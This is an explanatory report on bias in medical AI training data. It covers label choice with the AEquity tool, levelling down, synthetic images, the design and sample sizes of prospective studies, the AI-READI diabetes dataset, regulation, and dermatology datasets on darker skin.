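The developer starts with a small sample with equal numbers from each group. The tool trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs each record. Reconstruction improves as the network gets more records, and the tool uses the curvature of that improvement to estimate how many records each group needs. The "AEq" score is the base-2 logarithm of this estimate, so a group that scores one point higher needs about twice as many records.

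The tool calculates a score for each group, and for the groups combined, under every label the developer is considering.

| Result | Advice |
|---|---|
| The groups' scores differ less under one label than under the others | Use that label |
| The combined score is lower than each group's own score | Collect equal numbers from each group |
| The combined score is higher than either group's own score | Collect more from the group with the higher score |

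The team first tried the tool on the data behind the cost-based algorithm, using 1,024 patients. Among patients rated high-risk by total cost, the scores for Black and White patients differed by 0.47, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, there was no detectable difference (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). This result favoured the label that had selected the most Black patients in the original study. Among lower-risk patients, some difference remained under all three labels.

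Identifying the better label from such a small sample is useful, but researchers already knew the answer and had supplied the three labels to choose from. The score also measures how hard a group's data are to learn, not whether the label is right. If a laboratory lost a random 40% of one group's positive results, the remaining positive patients would look just as varied as before, and the tool could miss the problem. Conversely, a disease that takes more forms in one group could produce different scores even with a perfect label. Gulamali and colleagues accept that when the tool identifies a distorted label, someone still has to obtain a better one.

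### Smaller gaps and levelling down

The team next simulated data collection for nine findings on chest X-rays by drawing up to 30,000 images from existing data, following the tool's recommendations. The difference in AUC between Black and White patients shrank by between 29% and 96.5%, depending on the finding. The table shows the AUCs for some of these findings.

| Finding | White patients, before and after | Black patients, before and after | Reported reduction in gap |
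|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.64, 0.69 | 90.6% |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.79 | 60.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.75, 0.76 | 96.5% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.64 | 59.5% |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.65, 0.61 | 29.0% |

The results for atelectasis and oedema are real improvements because AUCs rose for both groups, and rose more for Black patients. The 96.5% reduction for cardiomegaly is small in absolute terms, since the gap was only about 0.01 to begin with. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the model got worse for White patients. For consolidation, the model got worse for both groups, and the gap stayed at 0.02 when rounded to two decimal places.

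The pneumonia and consolidation results are examples of levelling down, or narrowing a performance gap by making the model worse for the better-served group or for everyone. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that a developer could do this by replacing some predictions with coin tosses. If a model detects 90% of cases in Group A and 70% in Group B, tossing a coin for a random half of Group A's patients would lower its sensitivity in that group to 70%, closing the gap without detecting any more cases in Group B.

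*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) makes the ethical case against this with an invented lung cancer model that works less well for Black patients. Once developers have improved it for Black patients as far as they can without an unacceptable loss of accuracy, they can narrow the gap further only by making it worse for White patients. That seems very hard to defend in diagnosis, where missing one person's cancer doesn't help anyone else. It is different when patients compete for a fixed number of places, as in the care management programme, because a lower score for one patient can give the place to someone sicker.

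Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between groups, even the best possible model built on the existing data will have a gap, and developers can close it only by adding information or accepting worse predictions. *Open Challenges* recommends reporting every group's results before and after a change. This shows whether any group's results got worse, which a percentage reduction in the gap can hide.

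Gulamali and colleagues also tested a larger model, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. For four of the nine findings, the tool recommended keeping the original mix of patients, so the results did not change. For one of these, an enlarged mediastinum (the central part of the chest), the AUC stayed at 0.69 for White patients and 0.66 for Black patients.

Results for the other five findings were mixed. For pneumonia, the AUC for Black patients rose from 0.771 to 0.784 with no loss for White patients. But for atelectasis and pneumothorax (air around the lung), AUCs fell slightly in both groups. The choice of model affected AUC far more than rebalancing did. Before any rebalancing, the AUC for atelectasis in Black patients was 0.64 with the smaller model and 0.85 with the larger one.

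### A different outcome in a national survey

The third test used a US national health survey of 47,261 people, with death from any cause as the outcome. The scores for Black and White participants differed by 1.00 for death within one year and by 0.60 for death within five years, so the team chose the five-year label. It then trained a model on data with extra records from Black participants. The paper reports that this reduced the gap in AUC by up to 80%.

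The baseline model predicted one-year deaths using the survey's ordinary mix of participants, so the label and the mix changed together. The paper reports that both changes contributed to the smaller gap. However, a smaller gap in predicting five-year survival doesn't help a doctor who needs to predict one-year survival.

The reason for adding Black participants is also unclear. The paper states that the combined score was higher than both groups' scores, but it reports 7.00 for the combined data, 7.00 for White participants and 6.6 for Black participants. The tool's written rule gives priority to the group with the higher score, which here was White participants.

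In all three tests, Gulamali and colleagues selected records from existing data. A hospital that followed their advice would have to recruit new patients, perhaps at clinics with different scanners and record-keeping, and its model could then learn the kind of shortcuts that Compton and colleagues found. The team did not test the X-ray labels for bias because they had no better labels to compare them with.

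### Synthetic patients

Some researchers hope to generate images of the patients missing from a dataset instead of recruiting them. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) adapted an image generator to produce chest CT images from a written description of a patient's age, sex and COVID-19 status. They made 40,000 images, with equal numbers for every combination, and used them to train models that detect COVID-19.

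The team measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. The table shows the average coefficient across ten groups defined by age and sex, and the coefficient for the worst-served group.

| Training data | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced subset of the real images | 0.73 | 0.20 |
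| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic images, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic images, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic images first, then 585 real ones | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Balancing the real data by discarding images helped the worst-performing group slightly but lowered average performance. Mixing synthetic images with a few real ones made the model worse, probably because it learned the generator's quirks. Training on the synthetic images first and then adjusting the model with real ones worked much better for the worst-performing group. But when the synthetic set had the same uneven mix as the real data, models trained this way did worse on average than a model trained only on the real images.

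Ibrahim and colleagues describe the last row as a hundredfold reduction in real data, but this counts only the 585 real images used to train the classifier. The generator had already been trained on 62,829 other real images, more than the whole real training set. The paper's description of its data also implies that those 62,829 images served as the test set in these experiments. If so, the synthetic images could have carried information about the test patients into the classifier, and the reported gains may be too high.

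The generator was also poor at producing images of the requested age. When a separate model sorted the images into five age groups, its choice matched the requested group only 33% to 37% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The synthetic set may therefore have been much less balanced by age than intended.

The team also used synthetic images to test a model trained on real ones. For groups with fewer than 1,500 real test images, the synthetic test estimated performance more accurately than the real test, with an average error of 0.081 instead of 0.183. For larger groups, the real test was more accurate. The team checked the estimates against a bigger real dataset that included images used to train the generator, so a hospital with new patients might get worse results.

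*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) applies the same idea at a larger scale, with a demographically balanced set of more than 565,000 synthetic chest X-rays made with a generator called RoentGen-v2. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compares a newer generator with RoentGen-v2. Models trained on the newer generator's images had a higher median AUC in all ten sex, race and age groups, which is better evidence of levelling up than a smaller gap would be. But because this comparison is between two generators, it doesn't show that either can replace recruitment.

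*FairGen* (2026) reports fairness gains of 95.9% for skin images, 80.0% for chest X-rays and 35.2% for MRI scans. These percentages combine several measures, including the range in accuracy across groups, which can shrink when the best-served group gets worse results, so they need the same check as the AEquity percentages.

A generator also learns from the labels on its training images. When asked for a scan of a woman over 80 with COVID-19, it can draw only on scans labeled as showing the disease. If doctors missed the milder cases in women of that age, the synthetic scans will leave them out too, however many the generator makes.

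## How is a study designed to collect data fairly from the start?

A study can find the mild cases that hospital records lack if it tests people whom doctors would have sent home untested. In prospective collection, researchers fix the question, the outcome definition and the recruitment plan before they gather any data. Fairness-aware data design also requires that each of those choices produce data good enough to train and test a model for every group the model will serve.

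Each choice limits the ones that follow, so the order matters. Suppose a team wants to build a model to help family doctors decide which adults to send for a diabetes blood test.

### From the decision to the label

The team starts with the decision doctors will use the score to make, which is whom to test for diabetes today. The target outcome is therefore current but undiagnosed diabetes. A label such as "diagnosed within five years" would depend on who goes to the doctor.

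The definition also needs a cut-off and a time. The team might count a patient as having the condition if their blood sugar is above the diagnostic threshold in a sample taken within two weeks of the model's inputs. Those inputs can include only what a doctor would know before ordering the test. Otherwise the model may learn from the doctor's suspicion, as Epic's first sepsis model seems to have done.

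The team then chooses a reference standard and checks that it means the same thing in each group. HbA1c is convenient because patients don't have to fast, but it can be higher in some ethnic groups than in others at the same blood sugar level. The team could measure blood sugar directly, or run both tests on some participants from each group and compare the results.

Ideally, everyone in the study gets the test, whatever their doctor would have decided. If that costs too much, the team can test everyone doctors would test, plus a random sample of the rest. The table applies this to the earlier example of two groups with 100 infections each. The study tests a random quarter of the people doctors left untested and counts each infection found among them four times.

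| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Infections doctors find | 80 | 60 |
| People doctors leave untested | 600 | 800 |
| People the study tests from that group | 150 | 200 |
| Infections it expects to find | 5 | 10 |
| Estimated missed infections | 20 | 40 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 |

The totals are right on average, but chance could easily put the estimate of Group B's missed infections anywhere from about 20 to 60. The team can sample more heavily from people who seem at higher risk, as long as everyone has some known chance of being tested.

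### Recruitment, instruments, readers and refusals

The next step is to set a target number of participants for each group. Ill and healthy participants should come from the same places, and so should the different groups. If most of the Black participants attend one clinic and most of the White participants another, a model can use differences in the clinics' equipment as a cue. Participants should also be matched on age. In the Spanish AI4HealthyAging project, for example, the healthy volunteers were younger than the patients.

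The team should also check its instruments in each group before the main study by measuring some participants with both the routine device and a more accurate one. If an oximeter's readings have a standard deviation of 3 points, a study needs about 140 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in average error between them at the usual significance level. That is a small study for this field, but far larger than the ten subjects the current oximeter standard requires.

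If people have to interpret images or notes, the team writes the labelling rules before the reading starts. The rules cover who reads each case, how to treat borderline findings and whether "uncertain" counts as ill. It helps to hide the patient's group from the readers where possible and to keep every reader's answer, because a later auditor can't tell from a majority vote how the readers disagreed.

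Staff also record whom they invited, who declined and who dropped out. Without those records, a dataset can look balanced but misrepresent the groups in it. For example, a thousand Hispanic participants who all speak English and can take an afternoon off work don't represent Hispanic patients as a whole.

Before training begins, the team sets aside test data from every group. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals use it, shows why this must be done early. One of its test sets had about 14 American Indian and Alaska Native patients and about 26 in an "other" category. Largely because of these two groups, the confidence interval for the difference in AUC between groups ran from 0.25 to 0.72, which is too wide to be very useful.

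### How many people does a study need?

Testing usually determines the size of the study. Suppose the team expects the model to detect 80% of cases and wants to estimate each group's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of ill people it needs in each group is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.05, n is 246.

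Only people who have the disease can be used to measure sensitivity. If 5% of a group has the disease, the team has to test about 4,920 of its members to find 246 cases. If the group makes up a tenth of patients and the team recruits people in the order they arrive, the team needs about 49,200 patients in total. Even then, the group would have fewer than 246 cases about half the time, by chance. Testing about 5,300 members of the group gives a 90% chance of finding at least 246 cases.

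Comparing groups takes more people than measuring one.

| Goal | Cases per group | People per group at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points | 62 | 1,240 |
| Estimate it to within 5 points | 246 | 4,920 |
| Estimate the gap between two groups to within 5 points | 492 | 9,840 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 80% and 75% | About 1,090 | About 21,800 |

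A study with 246 cases per group can therefore show that a model works tolerably well in each group, but could easily miss a real 5-point gap between groups. Recruiting people who already have a diagnosis supplies cases cheaply, but it leaves out the undiagnosed patients whom the model is supposed to find.

### Oversampling and reweighting

The team can oversample the smaller group, which means inviting more people from it instead of recruiting people in the order they arrive. The team can then recruit 4,920 people from each of two groups, or 9,840 in total, instead of 49,200. The sample will no longer have the same mix of groups as the clinic.

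When a study oversamples a small group, its overall results need to be weighted to correct for this, but the results for each group don't. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If Group B is 10% of a clinic's patients and 50% of the sample, its members get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and members of Group A get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Suppose the model detects 90% of cases in Group A and 70% in Group B, and the disease is equally common in both. The unweighted average is 80%, but the weighted average is 88%, which is the detection rate the clinic should expect.

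Unequal weights make the overall figure less precise, so the 9,840 participants give about as much information about overall performance as 6,000 people chosen at random. The design still suits a team that mainly wants to know how the model works in Group B.

Oversampling ill people also inflates predicted risks. If half the sample has the disease but only 10% of patients do, the developer has to divide the predicted odds by nine. A predicted risk of 80% then becomes 31%, and 50% becomes 10%. When prevalence differs between groups, each group needs its own correction, or the scores will be too low for the group with more disease.

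### AI-READI

A US project called AI-READI, funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), has tried to build a dataset along these lines for type 2 diabetes. Its protocol, *Cross-sectional design and protocol for artificial intelligence*, sets a target of 4,000 people aged 40 or over, with equal numbers of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White participants, equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers at each of four stages of diabetes: no diabetes; prediabetes or diabetes controlled by lifestyle; diabetes treated with drugs other than insulin; and diabetes treated with insulin. The target for each of the 32 combinations is therefore 125 people.

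Three university health systems, in Birmingham (Alabama), San Diego and Seattle, recruit the participants. Staff search the records of patients seen between 2020 and 2025 and send invitations in waves. Under the protocol, they track who joins and, in the next wave, invite more people from groups with too few participants. Every site recruits from all the groups, but in proportions that follow the local population, so a model might still be able to use the site as a clue to race.

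In the study described in *A Manual of Procedures for the Generation of the AI-Ready and Exploratory* (Matthies, Edberg and colleagues, 2026), participants fill in questionnaires and attend one visit of three to four hours, which includes blood and urine tests, an electrocardiogram, eye scans and a test of memory and thinking. They then spend ten days at home with a glucose monitor, a fitness watch and an air-quality sensor. Before running most of these tests, staff must practise on volunteers and have a manager approve the results.

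This meets the most important condition, because everyone gets the same measurements regardless of what a doctor suspected. But two parts of the design could still bias a model. The watch estimates blood oxygen with light, as a pulse oximeter does, so its readings may have a similar skin-tone error. The stages of diabetes also depend partly on treatment, so if doctors are slower to prescribe insulin to one group, its sicker members will count as having milder disease. A developer can avoid this second problem by using the glucose readings as the label.

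The AI-READI Consortium's *Flagship Dataset of Type 2 Diabetes from the AI-READI Project* (2024) lists who had joined by the end of July 2024, about a year after enrolment began.

| | Target | First 1,067 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 25% | 21% |
| Asian | 25% | 23% |
| Black | 25% | 27% |
| White | 25% | 29% |
| Women | 50% | 57% |
| Men | 50% | 43% |
| No diabetes | 25% | 36% |
| Prediabetes or lifestyle-controlled | 25% | 22% |
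| Drugs other than insulin | 25% | 29% |
| Insulin | 25% | 13% |

AI-READI is more racially balanced than two other diabetes datasets listed in *Glucose-ML* (2025), a review, in which 87% and 89% of participants are White. Both of these cover type 1 diabetes, so part of the difference may come from who has the disease. AI-READI had more trouble recruiting people on insulin, who made up about half their intended share of participants.

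The project also divides the data into training, validation and test sets. The validation and test sets each have 160 people, with 40 from each racial group and equal numbers of men and women. Balancing these sets is right in principle, but 40 people per racial group is very few. Even if all 40 had the condition a model was meant to detect, an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The split also leaves only 58 of the 140 people on insulin for training, because the other 82 are in the validation and test sets.

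Version 3 of the AI-READI dataset, released in December 2025, has 2,280 participants, 57% of the target. FAIR Data Innovations Hub's announcement, *Version 3 of the AI-READI Dataset is Released* (2025), does not break them down by race or sex.

### How AI-READI's plan changed

The "E" in AI-READI originally stood for "Equitable", but in the 2026 manual it stands for "Exploratory". The recruitment plan also changed, and staff now adjust invitation waves by diabetes stage and site, but not by race or sex. Matthies and colleagues still aim for roughly equal numbers of men and women, and they write that the project will "encourage enrollment of several race/ethnicities", which is much weaker than a target of 1,000 people per group.

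Other descriptions of the project still say that participants will be balanced by race and sex. These include the version 3 announcement and UC San Diego's *AI Ready and Exploratory Atlas for Diabetes Insights*, a listing for volunteers under the project's new name. Under the manual's plan, however, the racial mix of later participants will depend more on who volunteers.

The public release also withholds each participant's sex, race and ethnicity, which limits its use for checking a model for fairness. Purkayastha, Perumbilly and colleagues (2026) note this in *A Multimodal Type 2 Diabetes Registry on DHIS2*, which describes how they loaded version 3 into a health record system that many countries use. A developer can test a model on a set that the project balanced by race, but can't find out how well it works for Black participants. Without each participant's sex, Purkayastha and colleagues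 also could not classify one electrocardiogram measurement as normal or abnormal, because the normal range differs between men and women.

The project withholds this information to protect privacy, but it planned a second version with more sensitive data for researchers whose institutions sign an agreement. This is a reasonable compromise if access is practical. Hospitals and patient groups that can get only the public version still have to rely on an audit done by others.

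### The STANDING Together recommendations

Most developers will use data that somebody else collected, so they need to know how that was done. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out 29 recommendations from STANDING Together, an international project, with 18 for people who create datasets and 11 for people who use them.

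Dataset creators should describe which groups are in the data, which are missing and why, and how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity. They should report whether missing values, measurement errors or exclusions differ between groups. They should also state who chose the labels and how they were produced, and flag any at high risk of bias, such as proxies (for example, cost used in place of need) or labels that depend on one person's discretion.

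Under the recommendations, users should decide in advance which groups the model might put at risk, report its performance in each group with a measure of uncertainty, and then look for problems in groups they hadn't considered. They should also report any attempt to change how performance differs between groups, such as using separate thresholds. The recommendations don't endorse such methods, because researchers are still studying whether they are valid.

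The project involved more than 350 people from 58 countries. In the main consensus exercise, 194 people from 25 countries voted on draft recommendations in online surveys, and 26 people then met to settle the final list. The surveys made it hard to reject an item because at least 75% of respondents had to vote against it, and no item was rejected. The meeting removed three items and added one.

Nearly all the recommendations concern disclosure. The creators of a dataset with badly biased labels could satisfy them by disclosing the bias, and none requires anyone to test the patients whom doctors missed. Alderman and colleagues intend the recommendations to prompt questions, not to serve as a checklist, and they let funders and regulators decide whether to make them compulsory. Even so, honest documentation would save developers from many of the errors described earlier, which took outside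 researchers years to find.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has more detailed rules for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Under Article 10, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, error-free and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must examine the data for bias and address their assumptions about what the data measure, which comes close to requiring them to check whether the label matches the target outcome. The Act sets no minimum number of patients for any group.

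The Act originally gave makers of medical devices until August 2027 to comply with these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to as late as August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the data rules would not apply to them directly.

The United States has no general law on what medical AI training data must contain. In January 2025 the FDA published nonbinding draft guidance that recommends representative data and results by subgroup for AI devices. A 2022 law requires companies to submit diversity plans for some device studies and late-stage drug trials, starting 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance on the plans. The agency issued a draft of that guidance in June 2024, removed it from its website in January 2025 and restored it the next month after a court order.

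Other US rules apply to hospitals and software sellers. Since May 2025, health care providers that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The duty to identify such tools would not have covered the cost-based algorithm, which didn't use race, but a general ban on discrimination also applies. Another rule required sellers of certified record systems to disclose how well their predictive tools' training data represented different groups. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping that requirement.

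As federal requirements narrow, *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) offers hospital leaders a partial substitute, including sample contract clauses and a list of checks to make before buying an AI tool. A large hospital chain may be able to insist on such clauses, but a small hospital has less bargaining power. Runquist suggests a separate approach for small systems and those that mainly serve poorer patients.

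### Cost and time

AI-READI pays each participant $200 for completing the study and returning the devices, which is $800,000 for 4,000 people, before staff, scans and laboratory tests. Time may be a tighter limit than money. The project treats a site as lagging if it recruits fewer than eight people a week. Three sites recruiting eight people a week each would need more than three years to reach 4,000, and about four years to reach the 4,920 people needed for a single group in the earlier calculation.

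Much of this expense arises because AI-READI collects data for many possible uses. A team building a model for one decision might need only a short questionnaire and a blood test. It could also train the model on cheap existing records and spend its money on a smaller, carefully measured test set. The test set would show how wrong the training labels were, though it would not correct them. Sharing the data also spreads the cost. The AI-READI Consortium's description of version 2 reports 539 approved access requests.

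### Mistrust and the burden on small groups

AI-READI expects difficulty recruiting Black men, which its protocol links to mistrust rooted in events such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US government researchers left Black men untreated for decades. The project has an advisory board of 11 people from the communities around its sites. Its home devices record no sound, video or location, and participants receive some of their results, including a report on their blood sugar. Staff record any reason people give for declining to take part.

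Other parts of the design may put people off or exclude them. Matthies and colleagues instruct staff to ask participants for their driving licence, so the project can request state reports on any road accidents. The licence details stay out of the dataset, but someone who already distrusts official institutions could find the request alarming. Participants must also speak and read English, which the researchers acknowledge may make it harder to recruit Hispanic and Asian people. Translation would cost money, but sending more invitations would not bring in people whom the rules exclude.

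Equal targets also require recruiting a larger share of small groups. Suppose a health system has 47,500 eligible patients in Group A and 2,500 in Group B, and wants 1,000 from each. It needs about 2% of Group A and 40% of Group B. If fewer than 40% of Group B agree to take part, it can't meet the target, and several studies with the same aim could compete for the same people.

Pooling data from several health systems reduces the burden if they all measure everything the same way. A team can also accept a wider margin of error for a very small group and publish that margin, which is better than merging the group into "other". People are more likely to consider the burden fair if they have a say in the study and get something from it. STANDING Together recommends that dataset creators describe patients' role in the dataset and any efforts to share findings with them.

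### Recording race, and deciding which groups count

European data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as sensitive and forbids its use except on specified grounds, such as explicit consent or certain kinds of research. Some countries also rarely record it. France, for example, doesn't ask about race or ethnicity in its census, so a developer there may have no figures to compare a dataset with.

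The AI Act makes a narrow exception for developers of high-risk systems, who may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Researchers running a prospective study can more simply ask participants for consent at enrolment. Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing only group totals where recording an attribute could put people in danger, as with sexual orientation in some countries.

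People also disagree about which groups a study should balance. Racial categories vary between countries, and in some places caste or tribe matters more to health. For oximeters, skin tone is a better choice than race. No study can set recruitment targets for every attribute, because each one multiplies the number of combinations to recruit for. Adding income, split into two levels, to AI-READI's design would double its combinations from 32 to 64.

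A team should probably choose which groups to balance based on the decision the model will support. It can set targets for the few groups most likely to be harmed by a bad model, record other attributes without balancing them, and check those for problems afterwards. People from the affected groups should help make the choice, because researchers can overlook a group that matters.

American Indian and Alaska Native adults have the highest prevalence of diabetes among US adults, according to *Glucose-ML*, but AI-READI has no recruitment target for them. All 1,067 participants in version 2 appear in one of the project's four chosen groups. Adding a fifth target would not solve the problem, because many Indigenous communities want authority over data about their own people, and letting hundreds of outside researchers download the dataset may conflict with that. STANDING Together asks dataset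 creators to respect such claims where they apply. A community might prefer to run its own study and decide who can use the results.

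## Has purpose-built data collection reduced disparities?

A study planned around fairness can succeed at three stages. Its dataset can include patients whom older datasets left out, a model trained on that dataset can perform more equally across groups, and those groups' care or health can become more equal. Each stage is harder to demonstrate than the one before, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next.

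Several teams have built skin disease datasets to include darker skin. Most of them describe skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types, from I (palest) to VI (darkest), based on how easily skin burns and tans. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that the scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone.

### Diverse Dermatology Images

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, assembled 656 photographs of skin lesions, each with a biopsy result. The purpose-built dataset, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), was retrospective, as the team chose the lesions from Stanford clinic records for 2010 to 2020. For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), the team looked for one on light skin (types I and II) in a patient of the same sex and similar age, with the same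 diagnosis if possible. This gave 207 images of dark skin (48 showing cancer) and 208 of light skin (49 showing cancer). The other images show types III and IV.

The team tested three existing models that distinguish cancers from harmless lesions. Their AUCs fell from between 0.88 and 0.94 in earlier tests to between 0.56 and 0.67 on the new images. All three did worse on dark skin. DeepDerm, one of the three, caught 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin at its original threshold.

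The team then trained two of the models further on 60% of the new images and tested them on another 20%, averaging the results over 20 random splits. They couldn't retrain the third model, ModelDerm, because they could access it only through an online service. The table shows the AUCs.

| Model | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
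| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The gap closed because the models improved on dark skin, and neither got worse on light skin. The team had also tried three training methods meant to make a model perform more evenly across groups, using only DeepDerm's original data. With these methods, DeepDerm's AUC on dark skin was still 0.50 or below. New data therefore helped where these methods had not, although the team had defined the groups by image source and diagnosis rather than skin tone.

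The result is still fragile because each test set contained only about ten cancers on dark skin, and its photographs came from the same clinics as the extra training images. A model with a good AUC can also still miss most cancers at the threshold used. Before further training, the HAM 10000 model had an AUC of 0.72 on light skin but detected only 2% of the cancers there at its original threshold.

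It is also unclear what the models learned from the new images. HAM 10000 had been trained only on pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument with its own light, so the extra training added ordinary photographs as well as dark skin. Separating the two effects would require comparison with a second version of the model, trained further on the same number of photographs from the same clinics but with light skin only. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) suggests that colour contrast is another factor. Models did worse when a lesion was close in colour to the surrounding skin, and further training on varied images narrowed that gap too.

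### Was it the skin tone or the disease?

The two groups of patients in DDI also had different cancers. Common types such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The other cancers on dark skin were unusual diagnoses such as mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma that appears in the skin. When Daneshjou and colleagues removed the uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared, with an AUC of 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark skin. The other two models still had gaps of 0.09 and 0.13. All of these figures are imprecise because only 16 cancers on dark skin remained.

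*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) also found that a model's errors were associated with the type of skin condition. They were not associated with the patient's demographics. The study was retrospective and covered 2,500 cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco. The model was counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top three suggestions. Further training that included extra examples of rarer conditions raised accuracy from 74% to 86% on photographs taken by clinicians, and from 71% to 84% on those taken by patients. This is good evidence for collecting data to fill a known gap, but much weaker evidence about dark skin, because only 63 of the cases with a recorded skin type were type V or VI.

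*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison and concludes that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. Kunwor and colleagues froze a model trained on skin cancer images and trained a simple classifier on top of it for each new dataset. Balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers across categories, was 0.62 on familiar kinds of lesion but 0.21 on a dataset made up mostly of rashes and infections, where guessing would score about 0.14. On DDI, the best and worst skin tone groups differed by only 0.14, and the worst group had the lightest skin.

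That conclusion depends partly on how they measured the gaps. The DDI classifier had already trained on DDI images of every skin tone before the experiment measured the gap, and similar training had closed the gap for Daneshjou and colleagues. DDI also has only two possible answers, so guessing scores 0.5, and a difference of 0.14 is a large part of the range between guessing and a perfect score. However, comparing the best and worst of three small groups exaggerates the effect of skin tone, because their scores will always differ somewhat by chance. The experiment does clearly show that a model trained on cancers is badly prepared for eczema, whatever the patient's skin tone.

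The meta-analysis *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* found that a disparity remains in lesion diagnosis, with a pooled AUC 0.07 lower on darker skin. Equal numbers of images may not be enough to remove it. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* compared a model trained on cancers in skin types I to III with one trained on the same number of images from types IV and V, and the model trained on types IV and V did worse. Few images of darker skin were available, so the result may not hold in larger samples.

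A study that recruits the patients a clinic will see captures both their skin tones and their diseases, so its organisers don't have to decide whether the disparity comes mainly from missing skin tones or missing diseases. The cause matters more to a team that can collect only one kind of new data. If missing diseases are the main problem, photographs of eczema on any skin would help, and a team that added only melanomas on dark skin would miss most of the benefit.

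### Better images with worse labels

The biopsies may have contributed as much to DDI's value as its range of skin tones did. Daneshjou and colleagues asked three dermatologists to judge each lesion from its photograph. By majority vote, the dermatologists identified 84% of the cancers on light skin and 40% of those on dark skin. Among common cancers, they identified 93% on light skin and 62% on dark skin.

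Many developers use labels of this kind. A team that collected thousands of photographs of dark skin and had dermatologists label them by eye would improve representation but add label bias. If it then combined these photographs with an older archive of biopsied lesions on light skin, label quality would depend on skin tone.

DDI's labels are still selective, because doctors biopsy only what they find suspicious, and they may overlook more cancers on dark skin.

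### Recruiting through search advertisements

Prospective studies can reach people before a doctor has selected them. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN), the set of rash and infection images that Kunwor and colleagues used. Google showed ads to US adults who searched for terms such as "rash pictures" and invited them to contribute photographs of their own skin. About 657,000 people saw an ad and 5,749 made a submission. After checks, the team released 10,408 images from 5,033 contributions.

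The method captured illness that clinical datasets tend to miss. More than half of the conditions had begun within the past week, and fewer than 5% were growths such as moles and cancers, which dominate older collections.

It did less for racial balance. Two-thirds of the contributors who gave their race or ethnicity were White. Compared with the census, Asian, Hispanic and African American people were underrepresented, while American Indian and Alaska Native people were overrepresented. Two-thirds of the contributors who stated their sex were women. On the Monk scale, a newer measure of skin tone with ten shades, fewer than 1.5% of people fell into the three darkest. The team had not tried to recruit more people from any group, so the dataset consists of whoever saw the advertisements while searching and replied.

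Even the 1.5% figure depends on who rated the photographs, because annotators in the United States and India produced different distributions of skin tone for the same ones.

Usually only one dermatologist labelled each case, using the photographs and whatever the contributor had written. Three dermatologists with ten answers from the contributor could suggest a diagnosis for 93% of cases, but one dermatologist with no answers could do so for only 59%. If some groups were less willing to fill in the questionnaire, more of their images would have no diagnosis. Ward and colleagues did not train a model, so their study provides evidence only about the first stage.

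### Skin disease in four African countries

Gottfrois, Gröger and colleagues (2024), in *PASSION for Dermatology*, prospectively collected images of patients missing from existing datasets. From 2020 to 2023, dermatologists in Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania photographed 1,653 patients with mobile phones, focusing on common childhood conditions such as eczema, scabies and fungal infections. The diagnoses came from examining patients and following them up, which should be more reliable than labelling from a photograph.

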